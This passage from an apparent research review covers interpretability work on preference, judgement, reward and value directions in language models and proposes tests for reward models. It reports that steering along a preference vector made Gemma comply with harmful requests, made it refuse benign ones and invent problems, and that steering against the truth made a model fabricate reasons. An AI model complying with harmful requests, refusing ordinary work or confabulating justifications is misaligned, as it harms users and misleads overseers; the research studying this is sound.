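The researchers steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the activations on one task's words and subtracting it on the other's. Across 150 pairs, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99 as they varied the steering from one extreme to the other. The added vector was at most 6% as long as the layer's average activation vector.

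These endpoints are somewhat exploratory because the researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results. The effect also depended on pushing the two tasks in opposite directions. Pushing only one of two benign tasks up left its probability at about 0.5, though pushing it down had a clear effect.

Steering worked best at layer 23 and stopped working above layer 35, whereas the probe was most accurate around layers 29 to 32 and stayed accurate in later layers. In Qwen, the probe was slightly more accurate than in Gemma, but steering moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs, but much larger vectors didn't help either. Qwen sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to be weak in such models.

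Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs after the preference vector was removed, while removing a random direction lowered agreement to between 75% and 96%. The vector is therefore enough to drive a choice but not necessary for one. The researchers suggest that the choice is spread over many directions, and that removing a random one can disrupt some of them.

They also looked for where Gemma stores its decision. They ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed more than half of the choices. In a follow-up, copying reversed about 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks and about 31% when the receiving prompt contained unrelated ones. So part of what Gemma stores there is the position of the chosen task, such as "the second one", which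 is neither value nor task identity.

Steering affected more than the model's choices between tasks. Adding the vector raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some benign ones. Under the evil persona, adding the vector raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9, but under the default assistant the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. So the vector's effect depends on the active persona, and the vector doesn't represent harmful content as such.

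### Obedience, salience and partial transfer

One objection is that the vector only tracks compliance with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering could make the evil persona choose a benign task, against its instructions. If the vector increased compliance, it should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task whichever task they steered. When they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn, steering still changed the probability of a choice from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 before the move. They had also trained the probe without any persona prompt.

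These replies count against a general urge to obey, but less strongly against a narrower version of the objection, in which the vector marks a task as fitting the current role. Adding that mark to a benign task would make the evil persona choose it, which is also what the experiment found. Tests on characters trained into a model's weights help address this objection because they use no persona prompt. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted the choices of eleven fine-tuned characters better than that model's own utilities did.

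The vector also doesn't seem to work just by marking a passage as important, so that the model picks whichever task stands out. Nine longer prompts each contained an ethical problem within a routine business request, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Adding the vector to the words that described the problem made Gemma less likely to point it out, whereas marking those words as important should have made the problem more noticeable. Subtracting the vector from the matching words in a harmless version made the model report non-existent problems in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage instead. Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every explanation based on salience or instruction following.

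The third objection, that probes transfer only partially between personas, is the most relevant to task identity. The researchers trained a probe for each of seven personas and tested it on the others. In every case, the probe's predictions matched the tested persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. But with the default assistant excluded, the predictions correlated at only 0.43 on average with the tested persona's utilities, and at 0.67 with the training persona's.

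A purely evaluative direction would predict the new persona's preferences, whereas a purely descriptive one would keep predicting the old persona's preferences. By this measure, the probes relied more on fixed features of the task than on the current evaluation. Training on several personas should discourage this, since the same task then has several values. Increasing the number of personas from one to four, with the number of training tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

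In one case, probes barely transferred between the default assistant and a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned to be a sadist. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe predicted its own model's utilities well, at 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The researchers treat this as a negative result and suggest that fine-tuning created a partly separate set of preferences.

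### A judgement axis

The preference vector's response to true and false claims suggests that it may belong to something broader than task choice. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction of this broader kind without fitting it to choices. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements on topics such as abortion, choosing the statements so that support and opposition were about equally common. They then took the activations just before the answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

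The first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. Differences in verdict therefore accounted for more variance than differences in topic did along any single direction. Taking the vectors just before the verdict probably contributed to this, because the model must have computed its verdict by then. Reward models also usually compute their scores at the end of the text, so their vectors might show a similar pattern.

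Lu, Song and Wang used this component to steer the model on a different task, judging whether news headlines were positive or negative. The judgements moved in the expected direction, even though the answer options were different letters. When the model simply had to choose between two words, steering favoured the positive word, with an estimated effect of 0.795. For neutral pairs such as apple and banana, the effect was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

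The axis was also compared with one derived from simple claims about alphabetical order, and the claims' positions along the two axes correlated at 0.995. Even perpendicular directions can give closely correlated scores, so this doesn't show that the axes point in the same direction. Steering across tasks is stronger evidence that the tasks share a representation.

The shared content seems to be the model's verdict, which can be wrong. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones. When the researchers steered the main model against the truth, it often made up reasons for its answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by stating that i comes before h. The main steering effects appeared in all eight chatbots the researchers tested. The axis may explain why the probes of Maiya and colleagues transferred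 between datasets, since those probes also read a model's verdict on a stated claim.

### Rewards in a maze

In these experiments, words such as "harmful" and "support" already have evaluative associations. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to avoid such associations by training several language models to move through mazes made of emoji. As Han explains in a summary, *How's it going?*, reaching a ruler was rewarded, reaching a rolodex was penalized, and reaching a receipt was neither rewarded nor penalized. The reward vector is the average activation for moves that led to a ruler, minus the average for moves that led to the other two outcomes. The punishment vector is calculated the same way for the rolodex.

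The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Part of this comes from the subtraction, which would give a cosine of −0.5 even if the three averages formed an equilateral triangle. Han therefore also subtracted only the average for neutral moves. This would give a cosine of 0.5 for the same triangle, but the vectors were still nearly opposite.

The researchers then used the vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. Adding the punishment vector made the models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack in their reasoning, refuse requests and express uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects. On maths and general-knowledge questions, the reward vector was more active on correct answers and the punishment vector on incorrect ones. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the vectors tracked more than confidence. The effects persisted when the researchers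 swapped which emoji brought the reward.

Vectors from the trained models had the same effects on models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning used an existing direction for how well things are going relative to the model's goals. The effects largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on one training method. If the conclusion holds more widely, a reward model built on a language model would have such a direction from the start, though the experiment doesn't show whether preference training would use it. It is also unclear how finely the vectors grade outcomes, since Han had not yet tested whether they track the total reward of a path.

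### After training on preference pairs

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) come closer to studying preference embeddings because they examined a model before and after training on preference pairs. They first built a value axis for Qwen3-8B from 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. After finding the rule, the assistant satisfies it again at some point in its next paragraph. The axis is the average activation after that point minus the average before it.

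The axis separated the two parts of a paragraph with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules not used to build it. It also scored correct code higher than corrupted code. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to revise its reasoning on maths problems, and steering towards low value made it more likely to.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to pick a different word from lists of options. They placed each option in the assistant's reply and read the axis there. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the reading for a copy's preferred word rose about 25 times as much as the readings for the other copies' words. Since every word was preferred in one copy and a control in the others, the words' meanings can't explain the difference.

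Training on preference pairs can change a value reading while the content stays the same. But a word other than the preferred one still had the highest reading in nearly two-thirds of trials. The preferred word's reading also didn't rise when the word appeared in the user's list, and steering an option in that list didn't make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than the desirability of an option. Gilg and colleagues, by contrast, could control Gemma's choice by steering the words of a task in the user's prompt, so the two vectors probably represent different things.

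These copies are chatbots trained to prefer one word, and they have no scoring head. Whatever the axis represents, the experiment doesn't show that training on one kind of preference improves judgements of another.

### The same test on a reward model

In a reward model, a prompt that changes what counts as a good answer can play the role of a persona. Let $a$ be a brief answer and $b$ a detailed one, and let prompt $p$ ask for brevity and prompt $q$ for detail. The test would use the four vectors in

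$$D = (h_{p,a} - h_{p,b}) - (h_{q,a} - h_{q,b})$$

Anything an answer contributes regardless of the prompt cancels, and so does anything a prompt contributes regardless of the answer. If $D$ is zero, no linear head can rank both pairs correctly. An evaluative direction $w$ has to satisfy

$$\langle w, h_{p,a} - h_{p,b} \rangle > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \langle w, h_{q,a} - h_{q,b} \rangle < 0$$

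RMGAP already includes answers that each fit a different prompt, but it compares scores, not vectors. To test whether different preferences share the same $w$, researchers could learn it from prompts that reverse the preference for length, then apply it to prompts that reverse the preference for formality or technical detail. They would need to run a text encoder on the same examples for comparison, because its vectors may also capture the match between a short answer and a request for brevity.

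Steering a reward model is less informative if researchers simply add a vector to the final embedding. With a linear head $u$, adding $v$ to every embedding raises every score by $\langle u, v \rangle$ and leaves all rankings unchanged. Removing a direction can tell them more. If $v$ has length 1, removing it changes the score to

$$\langle u, h \rangle - \langle u, v \rangle \langle v, h \rangle$$

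Suppose researchers learn $v$ from maths pairs and remove it from the embeddings of medical answers. If the medical ranking gets much worse, and removing random directions has no such effect, the reward model uses the same direction in both subjects. If only the maths ranking gets worse, the model uses separate quality directions for the two subjects. At the final layer, researchers can calculate exactly how the removal changes the scores, so other directions can't compensate undetected, as they may have done when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma. At earlier layers, the rest of the network processes the altered activations, so only an experiment can show how the scores change.
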